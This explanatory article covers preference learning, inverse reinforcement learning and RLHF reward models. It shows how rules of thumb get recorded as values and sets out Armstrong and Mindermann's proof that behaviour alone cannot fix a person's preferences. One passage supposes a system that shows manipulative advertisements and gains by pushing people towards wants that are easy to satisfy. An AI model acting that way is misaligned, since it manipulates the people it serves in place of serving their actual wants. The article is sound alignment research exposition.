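# How preference learning misreads the values of people who choose by rules of thumb

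## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Preference learning is a family of statistical methods for working out what people value from what they choose. An analyst collects a record of choices, assumes some link between choosing a thing and valuing it, and fits a numerical model of the person's values to the record. Economists have studied consumers this way for decades, and AI developers now use similar methods to train robots and language models. The conclusions depend on the assumed link. For example, a shopper who would be happy with any decent pasta sauce might buy the first acceptable jar they see, which is at eye level. The shop then has a record of one brand bought and eleven left on the shelf. The record would be the same if the shopper had compared all twelve and liked that brand best.

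### Revealed preference and reward functions

Economists have traditionally taken the first reading. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, because nobody can measure satisfaction directly. A consumer who can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first has revealed a preference for it, hence the name "revealed preference". The method requires consumers to be consistent, which means never buying the second basket when the first is also affordable. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases passes a consistency test of this sort, some utility function (a rule that gives each basket a number) fits the whole record, so that every purchase was the highest-scoring basket within the budget. This proof shows only that such a function fits the purchases. A consumer can pass the test out of habit, without ever weighing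 one basket against another.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine-learning researchers adopted this way of thinking, usually with the word "reward" in place of "utility". A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the chooser values it. A chooser is any person whose choices an analyst observes to infer their values. A reward function for sauce might give one brand 5 points and another 4, and subtract a point for every extra dollar. The numbers rank the options and also specify how much of one good thing the chooser would give up for another.

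Many choices come in sequences. A driver makes hundreds of small adjustments on the way to work, and no single turn of the wheel shows much about what the driver values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is preference learning for tasks with several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the analyst starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats IRL as the rough counterpart of revealed preference. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) had already made the link explicit by restating IRL as the old statistical problem of finding out whether someone prefers some events to others, and by how much.

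An analyst can treat both a demonstration and a purchase as choices from a set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) gave a general account of this approach in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. When a person compares two robot movements, the set contains only those two, and everyone can see them. When a person demonstrates a movement, the set contains every movement the person could have made instead. The analyst has to guess what those were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference about what the person values. The same problem arises with the sauce shopper, who did not reject the jars they never noticed.

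### The Boltzmann-rational model

People slip. They misread labels and press wrong buttons, and an analyst who took every choice as the best available would have to explain each slip as a preference. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. Under this model a chooser picks better options more often, and errs at random. The probability of choosing option c from a set of options is

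P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r is the reward function, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. For tasks with several steps, analysts commonly replace r(c) with the total reward that the chooser can expect after taking action c and acting as well as possible from then on.

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β r(A)) leaves

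P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which matters in practice because so much of the data comes in pairs, from the driverless-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine survey to the comparisons used to train language models. The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two options, so adding ten points to both leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

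The parameter β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0, the chooser picks between two options at random, whatever they are worth. As β grows without limit, the chance of choosing the better option approaches 100%. Between these extremes, errors become rarer as the difference in reward grows. With β = 1, a chooser takes the better option about 73% of the time when it is one point ahead and about 95% of the time when it is three points ahead. With β = 3, a one-point lead is enough to reach 95%.

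To learn a reward function, the analyst uses the formula in reverse, favouring candidate reward functions that make the observed choices more probable, perhaps after weighting them by their initial plausibility. If a shopper takes brand A over brand B nine times in ten, then β(r(A) − r(B)) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The choices determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 2.2 points with β = 1 and a gap of 1.1 points with β = 2 predict the same purchases, so analysts need outside information to estimate β, such as choices between options whose rewards they already know. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the Bradley–Terry model amounts to setting β to 1. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) still describe using a single constant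 β for all people and all comparisons as the normal practice.

That practice leads to errors when the constant is too high, because the analyst then mistakes slips for strong evidence of preference. Overestimating β was particularly harmful to the inferred reward in the experiments and proofs of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

Skalse and Abate list two other models of the chooser that dominate IRL alongside Boltzmann rationality. One assumes perfect optimality, and the other assumes the chooser maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. All three assume the chooser takes the rewards of all the options into account. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of choosing one jar over another depend only on the rewards of those two jars, so their position on the shelf makes no difference unless the shopper values position for its own sake.

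### Choosing by rule of thumb

The shopper who took the first acceptable jar was using a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and shelf position determined which acceptable jar that was. In 2011, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave the standard definition of a heuristic as a strategy "that ignores part of the information" to decide faster, more frugally or more accurately than a more complex method would allow. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition.

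Someone who follows a lexicographic rule chooses by the most important feature that differs between the options and ignores all the others. A flat-hunter who puts rent first takes the cheaper of two flats, even if it saves only five dollars a month and adds an hour to the commute. The flat-hunter considers the commute only if the rents are equal.

Tallying gives every feature the same weight and ignores the size of each advantage. The chooser counts the features that favour each option and takes the option with the higher count. A job offer with slightly better pay and a slightly nicer office therefore beats one with twice the holiday, two features to one.

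A threshold rule simplifies a single feature by treating a quantity as either "enough" or "not enough". Cousins and colleagues give the example of people deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some looked only at whether a patient had any dependents, so a parent of one counted the same as a parent of five. Threshold rules combine easily with the other shortcuts, since a chooser can first reduce each feature to yes or no and then count the yeses.

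Satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. The sauce shopper does this, and so does a survey respondent who ticks the first acceptable answer. Their choices can therefore depend on the order in which they see the options. Jeon and colleagues use the word more loosely when they derive the Boltzmann formula. They apply it to an agent whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. This agent does not look through options in order, so the formula does not describe a shopper who stops at the first acceptable jar.

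Choosing by a rule of thumb can be reasonable. Comparing twelve jars on price, taste, salt and sugar takes several minutes, and the best jar may be only slightly better than a decent one picked at random. For harder problems, a full comparison may be impossible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many everyday decisions are computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of calculation would find the best answer.

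Whether shortcuts also reduce accuracy depends on the setting. Horter and colleagues describe heuristics as trading accuracy for speed, which is often true under time pressure. But Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition allows for rules that are more accurate than elaborate methods, and some are. A person who weighs ten features has to learn ten weights from limited experience and will get some badly wrong, while someone who tallies has no weights to learn. When each feature is a weak predictor and past cases are few, tallying can better predict which job or flat will turn out well.

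### Copying behaviour and learning values

How much misreading a rule of thumb matters depends on the analyst's aim. Skalse and Abate distinguish two aims. The first is imitation, where the analyst wants a machine that behaves as the person does, and a reward function is at most a convenient step toward building it. The second is to learn what the person really wants.

To imitate people's choices, a model only needs to predict them correctly. Suppose the shopper takes brand A nine times in ten because the shop puts it at eye level nine weeks in ten. A stock manager who wrongly attributes this to a 2.2-point liking for brand A will still order the right number of jars, as long as the shop keeps shelving the brands the same way.

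But an assistant that shops for this person using the inferred reward function would pay extra for brand A, or wait a week for it to come back into stock, when the jar beside it would have served just as well. To avoid this mistake, the assistant needs the person's actual reason for buying brand A, but the wrong reason fits the purchase record perfectly.

A model can predict choices accurately and still contain much larger errors than this one. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers writing about the pitfalls of IRL, imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small mistake about how the work leads to it could easily score lower, and an analyst who ranks models by accuracy would then keep the wrong one. Steinhardt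 and Evans consider the objection that the right motive should show up in the details, because people who study for an exam go about it differently from people who read for pleasure. They find this reasonable, but point out that researchers once expected language models with built-in grammatical structure to predict text better than models that only tracked which words follow which, and the simpler models predicted it better.

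Inferring the wrong motive can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. In another of their examples, a person walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes that the person knew the opening hours will conclude that the person wanted a walk. If the person can choose between a stroll and a cup of coffee the next day, the analyst will wrongly predict the stroll. The mistake here is about what the person knew, rather than how the person decided, as it was with the sauce shopper, but both mistakes lead to a false belief about what the person wants.

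The main reason to infer a reward function is that it can still apply when circumstances change. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a machine learns to repeat the actions it has observed in each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the surroundings can make copied behaviour useless, while a description of what the person was after still applies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same hope that a reward function can, in principle, carry over to conditions in which nobody has watched the expert act. A reward function that records the effect of shelf position as taste loses this advantage. If brand A moves to the bottom shelf, the analyst will still predict that the shopper chooses brand A, but the shopper will take whatever is now at eye level.

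Knowing a person's motive also helps a machine do better than the person did. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reported that their method could recover an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent acted suboptimally, and could then find behaviour that served those preferences better than the agent's own. They modelled the agent's lapses with a version of the Boltzmann formula. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person. To improve on the person, the machine also needs an account of which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and behaviour alone does not supply one. For the sauce shopper, the machine needs to know whether to honour a preference for eye-level jars or work around it.

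### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method for training language models, applies the two-option Bradley–Terry formula on a large scale. As Horter and colleagues describe, developers first collect comparisons from raters, who pick the response they prefer from two responses to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any response a single score, by adjusting it until the differences in score make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including responses to prompts that no rater has seen.

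## How a rule of thumb is recorded as a value

The Bradley–Terry formula turns any record of comparisons into scores, even when the people comparing never weighed the options. If someone chooses by a very simple rule, the scores can end up reflecting that rule rather than how much the person values each option.

### A job-seeker and three perks

A job-seeker compares offers two at a time. An offer may include a day a week working from home (A), an extra week of holiday (B) and free coffee (C). Each perk appears in half of all offers, independently of the other two. The job-seeker follows a lexicographic rule. If only one offer has A, they choose it. If the offers tie on A, they compare them on B in the same way, and if they tie on B too, on C. If the offers are identical, they flip a coin.

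If one offer includes the day at home (A) and the other doesn't, the job-seeker always takes the offer that includes it.

An offer that is better on B wins 75% of the time. In half of the pairs, the two offers differ on A, so the person chooses by A. The offer that is better on B is also better on A in half of these pairs, which gives it wins in 25% of all pairs. In the other 50%, the offers tie on A, so the person chooses by B and the offer wins.

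When C favours an offer, A decides half of the pairs, B a quarter and C the last quarter. The offer wins half of the pairs that A or B decides (37.5% of all pairs) and all of those that C decides (25%), so it wins 62.5% in total.

These rates exceed 50% by 50, 25 and 12.5 percentage points, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. (The average marginal component effect, a common measure in surveys of moral dilemmas, gives the same three figures here.) An analyst might therefore give the day at home 4 points, the holiday 2 and the coffee 1, and predict that the job-seeker takes the offer with more points. Three perks make eight possible offers and 28 pairs of different offers, and the prediction is right for all 28. The day at home outscores the holiday and the coffee together, 4 to 3, and the holiday outscores the coffee, 2 to 1, so the offer with the highest-ranked perk on which the two differ always has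 more points.

A standard fit would find these weights too. Suppose the chosen offer must lead by at least one point in every pair. Coffee must then be worth at least 1 point. Holiday must be worth at least a point more than coffee, which makes 2, and the day at home must be worth at least a point more than both together, which makes 4. A Bradley–Terry fit with a very slight penalty on large weights gives nearly the same proportions.

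The match between the rule and a weighted sum holds for any number of yes/no features, provided that each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states this as a theorem about Take The Best and credits the proof to Martignon and Hoffrage. Take The Best is a lexicographic rule for guessing facts, such as which of two cities is larger.

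Analysts usually test a fitted model by holding back some of the choices and checking whether the model predicts them. The 4-2-1 model correctly predicts every held-back choice that wasn't decided by a coin flip, and would still do so if the analyst collected more pairs of this kind.

Ordinary data are less tidy, but they rarely distinguish a rule from a set of weights either. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted weights to 51 real datasets, where the task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure. Using only the most heavily weighted feature that differed between the two gave the same answer as using all the weights in 96% of pairs in the median dataset when the features were yes/no, and in 85% when they were numeric. Few of the fitted weights fell off as steeply as 4, 2 and 1. The two methods agreed mostly because the lesser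 features seldom combined to outweigh the top one. These were prediction problems, but the arithmetic is the same for preferences. In *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, van de Kaa (2017) examined two Dutch surveys on how people trade travel time against money and found that several different rules could have produced most of the recorded patterns of answers.

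A rule-based model can sometimes predict choices better than a weighted one, because the analyst may fail to estimate suitable weights even when they exist. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, cite simulations in which fitted weights predicted perfectly lexicographic choices less well than a lexicographic model did. In their own study, 142 people rated and ranked ski jackets, and the weighted model predicted held-back answers better overall, though a lexicographic model did better for a considerable minority of participants. They add that most users of weighted models want them only for prediction.

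### What the weights get wrong

Suppose one employer offers three extra weeks of holiday but no day at home, and another offers a day at home but no extra holiday. The fitted weights give the holiday 6 points and the day at home 4, so they predict that the job-seeker will take the first offer. The job-seeker takes the second, because they compare days at home first and ignore everything else if the offers differ on that. An assistant using the 4-2-1 weights to negotiate for them would have given up the day at home in exchange for the extra holiday, even though they always choose the offer with the day at home.

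The original record could not have revealed this, since no offer in it had more than one extra week. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would have fitted that record just as well and would get the new choice right, but they would fail at eleven weeks, and any other finite weights would also fail at some quantity.

The weight on coffee is a different sort of mistake. The job-seeker may not care about coffee at all, and may consider it only because having a reason to choose feels better than flipping a coin. Coffee still gets a quarter of the weight of the day at home. An employer who trusted these weights would expect five more small perks with the same weight as coffee to outweigh the day at home.

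Some psychologists doubt that there is always a true exchange rate. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching share no common scale, nothing can settle whether 22 points of h-index make up for 3 points of teaching, so the selectors have to choose by one standard alone. Walasek and Brown concede that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but they argue that much puzzling behaviour is less surprising without one, and that lexicographic rules suit such choices because they require no trade-offs. On their view, "4 to 2" could describe an exchange rate that the job-seeker does not have.

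### The same chooser, different questions

The job-seeker's apparent values also depend on which offers they see. Suppose most employers now have the same policy on working from home, so that A differs in only 10% of pairs, while B and C vary as before. When B favours an offer, that offer wins on A 5% of the time and loses on A 5% of the time. In the other 90%, A is tied and the offer wins on B. The job-seeker therefore takes it 95% of the time, up from 75%. The figure for C rises from 62.5% to 72.5%. The job-seeker still chooses in the same way, but an analyst who judged importance by these rates would conclude that holiday now mattered almost as much as a day at home.

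Fitting all the weights together reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the chooser makes mistakes. If the job-seeker takes the wrong offer in one pair in twenty, a Bradley–Terry fit to A and B gives the day at home about 1.9 times the weight of the holiday when the offers differ on A in half of the pairs, and about 1.6 times when they differ on it in a tenth. Tie-breakers get more weight when the options seldom differ on anything more important. This is one way a taste for long answers could get into the data used to train language models.

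A threshold rule leads to another false value. Suppose a hotel guest wants a pool but does not care how many there are. Hotels have zero, one, two or three pools, with each number equally common. The guest always picks a hotel with a pool over one without, and otherwise flips a coin. An analyst who assumes that each extra pool adds the same amount of reward will fit a slope of about 0.74 points per pool. The model predicts that the guest picks three pools over one 82% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. It also predicts that the guest picks one pool over none only 68% of the time, when they always do.

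Counting correct predictions would not reveal this error. "More pools" is the right guess whenever one hotel has none, and it is right half the time on the coin flips, where no model can do better. The analyst has to look separately at the pairs in which both hotels have a pool. Cousins and colleagues note that a linear model cannot capture a threshold like this, and that a neural network may learn it without revealing that the person used one.

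### Ignored features in choice experiments

Economists have studied this problem for decades in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ on several listed features. They call ignoring one or more of these features "attribute non-attendance". When cost is one of the features, economists can estimate how much a respondent would pay for another feature by dividing the weight on that feature by the weight on cost, so a respondent who ignores cost can badly distort the estimate.

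*Decision heuristic or preference?* measured the distortion among managers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The managers could choose one of two packages of outside help for dealing with doctors whose work had raised concerns, or decline both. Packages varied in advice, facilitation, behavioural assessment, clinical assessment and cost, which ran from £10 to £75 per full-time clinician. Of the 451 managers who replied, 330 had used the service before. The researchers first analysed the choices with an ordinary model, in which every manager weighs every feature. They then used a model that allowed for the 32 possible combinations of ignored features and estimated how common each was.

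The second model estimated that half of these experienced managers ignored cost and 37% ignored advice. Only about 5% considered all five features. The researchers then calculated willingness to pay in two ways. One assumes that people who ignored a feature valued it as much as everyone else did and were only saving effort, while the other assumes that it was worth nothing to them.

| Willingness to pay, experienced managers | Everyone weighs everything | Ignoring is a shortcut | Ignoring is a preference |
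|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | £114.58 | £52.18 | £65.29 |
| Full facilitation | £68.82 | £37.96 | £36.06 |
| Behavioural assessment | £42.08 | £34.80 | £19.27 |
| Fullest clinical assessment | £104.17 | £53.73 | £69.93 |

The figure for full advice fell by about half because the ordinary model had treated managers who ignored cost as if they hardly minded paying. Among managers who did consider cost, the weight on cost was about five times the ordinary model's estimate, while the weight on full advice only doubled. The estimate for one basic package as a whole, however, rose from £16.11 to either £55.72 or £36.99, because the ordinary model had also overestimated the managers' reluctance to buy any package.

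The choice between the last two columns depends on why people ignored features. *Decision heuristic or preference?* favours preference as the explanation. Experienced managers should have found the task easier and needed shortcuts less, yet they ignored more features than the 113 managers who had never used the service. In discussion groups held before the survey, some managers also described the advice as unhelpful or said they would handle such cases themselves.

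The comments are good evidence that some managers did not want some of the services. The comparison by experience is weaker evidence, because experts may also be better at taking shortcuts. Dieckmann and colleagues review research in which experts used information more selectively than novices, including professional auditors who relied mainly on a single cue. A model of this kind can also classify someone who cares only a little about a feature as ignoring it.

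People who ignore some features do not always distort the results. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on public transport fares, 122 people, or about 11%, picked the same option in all eight tasks, which suggested that they might be ignoring some features. Excluding these people hardly changed the main estimates. This check is fairly crude, though, since someone can ignore a feature without giving the same answer every time.

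### When one feature decides every answer

Some survey respondents appear to base all their choices on a single feature. In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) examined three Norwegian surveys in which people compared trips. One choice was between a 33-minute drive costing €1.80 and a 27-minute drive costing €2.26, with differing amounts of traffic information. Depending on the group and the set of questions, between 21% and 41% of respondents always chose the trip that was best on one feature, such as price or travel time.

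A person who always takes the faster trip might put time before money at any price. They might weigh the two but value time so highly that no fare saving in the survey would change their mind. Or they might value both and look only at time to get through the questions. The first two are easy to confuse when fares vary by less than a euro, since someone who would pay €5 to save six minutes gives the same answers as someone who would pay €50.

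The explanation matters because an ordinary model overstates the value of the feature respondents looked at if they are simplifying, but may understate it if the range of prices is too narrow.

Killi and colleagues think narrow ranges were the main cause. In the survey of drivers, 77% of the one-feature answers came from people who had said beforehand that the difference between the best and worst levels of that feature was "very important" to them, compared with 42% among other respondents. People with higher incomes were more likely to decide on time alone, as one would expect if they really valued time more. There was also no sign that one-feature answers became more common as people tired.

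One result makes it more plausible that some respondents used a shortcut. Most questions varied time and price by 25% either side of the respondent's usual trip, but one set for drivers varied them by only 10%. Among people who always chose the faster trip, the share calling the difference in time very important dropped from about 86% to 66%. Yet 17% of all drivers still chose by time alone, not far below the 19% to 22% in the earlier sets. Some of them apparently chose the faster trip every time to save a few minutes that they didn't consider very important.

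### Telling a rule from a set of weights

The most direct test is to offer a wider range. The analyst can offer the job-seeker three weeks of holiday in place of the day at home, then six, then ten. If the job-seeker switches, the switching point gives an exchange rate. If they never switch, the analyst learns only that the rate is higher than the largest offer, since someone who refuses ten weeks might accept twelve. Killi and colleagues suggest giving different ranges to different groups, and separately varying how complicated the choices are, because people who simplify should do so more when the task is harder. They also warn that wider ranges can make choices harder and so lead people to simplify more.

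Mistakes can also help show whether someone is weighing features or following a rule. A chooser who follows the Boltzmann formula with weights of 4, 2 and 1 takes the offer with the day at home 98% of the time when the other perks tie, but only 73% of the time when the rival offer has both holiday and coffee. A rule-follower who sometimes slips should be equally reliable in both cases. The test works poorly for people who rarely make mistakes, because someone whose weights had the same proportions but were much larger would almost never slip either. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people made 600 quick choices between job candidates. The researchers classed 59% of them as weighing and adding the features and 29% as using Take The Best. They knew what correct weighing would look like because they had told participants how important each feature was, but an analyst trying to discover someone's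 values doesn't know the weights in advance.

Forcing options to tie on some features can show whether people ignore a feature because they do not care about it. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, studied 1,432 Australians who chose between descriptions of ill health with five features, including pain and mobility. The researchers randomly assigned people to different sets of questions, and in some sets two of the five features were always the same for both options, which left less to compare. An estimated 22% to 28% of people considered all five features without forced ties, compared with 28% to 54% with them. People who did not care about pain would have had no reason to start considering it because other features tied, so at least some of the ignoring was probably a shortcut.

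In three of the four pairs of designs that Jiang and colleagues compared, the estimated share of people who ignored every feature was also higher with ties. When the researchers kept only the people who had considered all five features, the relative importance of the features changed, though in no consistent direction.

The analyst can also use a forced tie to test how much the job-seeker values the coffee. The two offers have the same day at home and the same holiday, but the one with coffee pays slightly less. A job-seeker who used coffee only to avoid a coin flip will probably take the higher pay.

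An analyst can go further and show people one feature at a time. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) study two models in which people notice each feature only some of the time and may decline to choose. They prove that choices about one feature at a time can separate attention from preference. When only one feature is shown, a person's choices between two options show which one they rank higher on it, and how often they accept an option offered alone shows how much attention the feature gets. The proof applies only to people who choose as one of the two models describes.

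## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from shortcuts

Wider ranges and forced ties help an analyst find out what a person would do in unobserved situations. But even if the analyst knew which jar the sauce shopper would take from every shelf the shop could set out, they could not tell from those choices alone whether the shopper likes eye-level jars or takes them to save time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of behaviour is not enough to answer questions like this. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

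### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process that turns R into behaviour, including any biases and shortcuts. Its output is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume the analyst already knows the policy and the workings of the environment exactly, so further observation would add no information.

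Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward function. Someone who pays a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to get A back seems irrational, but they may enjoy swapping.

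The same gap appears if the analyst works with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the analyst has to average over the planners the person might have, which requires a prior view of how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

An assistant that guesses the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the assistant follows,

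max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which the assistant's policy is at least half as bad as the worst policy could be under any reward function. The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10 points, the worst earns 0 and the assistant's earns 7. If R is right, the assistant loses 3 points. If −R is right, the best policy earns 0 and the assistant's earns −7, a loss of 7. The two losses add up to 10 whatever the assistant's policy earns, so one of them must be at least 5.

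This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones under which the shopper hates every edible sauce. It does not estimate how much an assistant would usually lose.

### Readings that fit every choice

A sensible reading of the sauce shopper gives every acceptable jar 1 point and every other jar 0. The planner scans the shelf from eye level and stops at the first jar that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that anyone can construct from any policy. They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function never changes the behaviour. Together, these results give four rivals to the sensible reading of the shopper.

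| Reading | What the shopper wants | How the shopper decides | What a trusting assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Any acceptable jar | Stops at the first jar that will do | Buy any acceptable jar |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Takes the first acceptable jar regardless of wants | Treat all jars alike, even inedible ones |
| Greedy planner | Exactly the jar taken each time | Picks the highest score | Insist on the eye-level jar |
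| Anti-greedy planner | Any jar except the one taken | Picks the lowest score | Buy one of the other jars |
| Sensible with both signs reversed | Unacceptable jars | Stops at the first jar they do not want | Buy what the shopper rejects |

The greedy planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward. To fit it to the shopper's choices, the analyst gives 1 point to whatever the shopper does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If brand A is at eye level this week and brand B is next week, A is worth 1 point this week and 0 next week. No purchase is a mistake on this reading, whereas all of them are on the anti-greedy one. All five readings still predict the same choice of jar for every possible arrangement of the shelf.

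The greedy reading is closer to ordinary practice than the anti-greedy one, which nobody would seriously propose. An analyst who treats every effect of shelf position as a taste already accepts part of the greedy reading.

How a machine interprets behaviour matters more when it can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases also fit another interpretation, in which the advertisements overrode people's decisions without changing what they want. If the system gives even a small probability to the first interpretation, it may expect to gain by pushing people towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

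### What more observation can resolve

Some ambiguities in preference learning are harmless or can be resolved. Armstrong and Mindermann take two kinds from earlier work by Amin and Singh. One, "representational" ambiguity, arises because adding ten points to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change the best course of action. This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes doesn't change either.

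"Experimental" ambiguity arises when the analyst has seen a person choose in too few situations. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view or may want the fastest route. The analyst can find out which by watching what the commuter does when roadworks slow the coast road, provided that the commuter chooses well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that a Boltzmann-rational chooser's behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

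Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the person is. Suppose the commuter keeps taking the coast road during the roadworks. They may love the view or be driving out of habit. Even if the analyst closes more roads and records more choices, every reward function can still be paired with a planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) that reproduces the whole record.

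New situations help if the analyst limits the possible planners. All the tests for telling a rule from a set of weights do this. For example, the test that gives the job-seeker a choice between coffee and slightly higher pay relies on the assumption that people don't give up money for things they are indifferent to.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

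Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits the person becomes a program for the policy with a line or so added. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are not much longer than the policy, so they are nearly as short as any pair that fits. The first combines a planner that ignores its input and follows the policy with a reward of zero. The greedy pair combines a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy with a planner that picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. Negating any other pair also takes only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as short as (p, R), and simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

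These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions above never add more than some small length c, and they prove both results for reasonable languages. They don't specify how small c must be, leaving that to judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

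They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones (Conjecture 9), and they offer three arguments for it.

A sensible account of a person has to include a great deal of detail about bias. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to give the size of this effect for each product and each person, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the person's policy already includes how much they would pay after seeing each number, so this argument alone does not show that the account needs any information beyond the policy.

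The second argument addresses that gap. Behaviour alone does not show whether it is a mistake. Someone has to judge that, and people judge differently. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Picking out one set of judgements therefore takes information beyond the behaviour itself. This is the best of the three arguments, although there might still be a short principle for making these judgements that most people would accept on reflection.

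Third, philosophers and scientists have long looked for such a principle without success. Armstrong and Mindermann present this only as suggestive evidence.

Without Conjecture 9, the degenerate readings are strong competitors, but they don't necessarily win. The proofs allow the sensible pair to be up to c bits shorter than the degenerate ones, which could be a large advantage in probability. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable. The conjecture is also about the behaviour of a whole human being, whereas for the sauce shopper, "stop at the first jar that will do" is hardly longer than the policy.

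Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. A measure that counts running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, which must evaluate the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a program that avoids nearly all of this extra work. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent reading, on which the person wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent reading in half of all situations and the greedy reading in the other half could still meet the requirement.

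### How people read each other

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews research that found that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschool children can also infer a preference when someone's choices look unlike a random draw.

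Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine could use the same assumptions if researchers managed to write them down. Some researchers have instead tried to learn the planner from data, starting from a Boltzmann-rational one.

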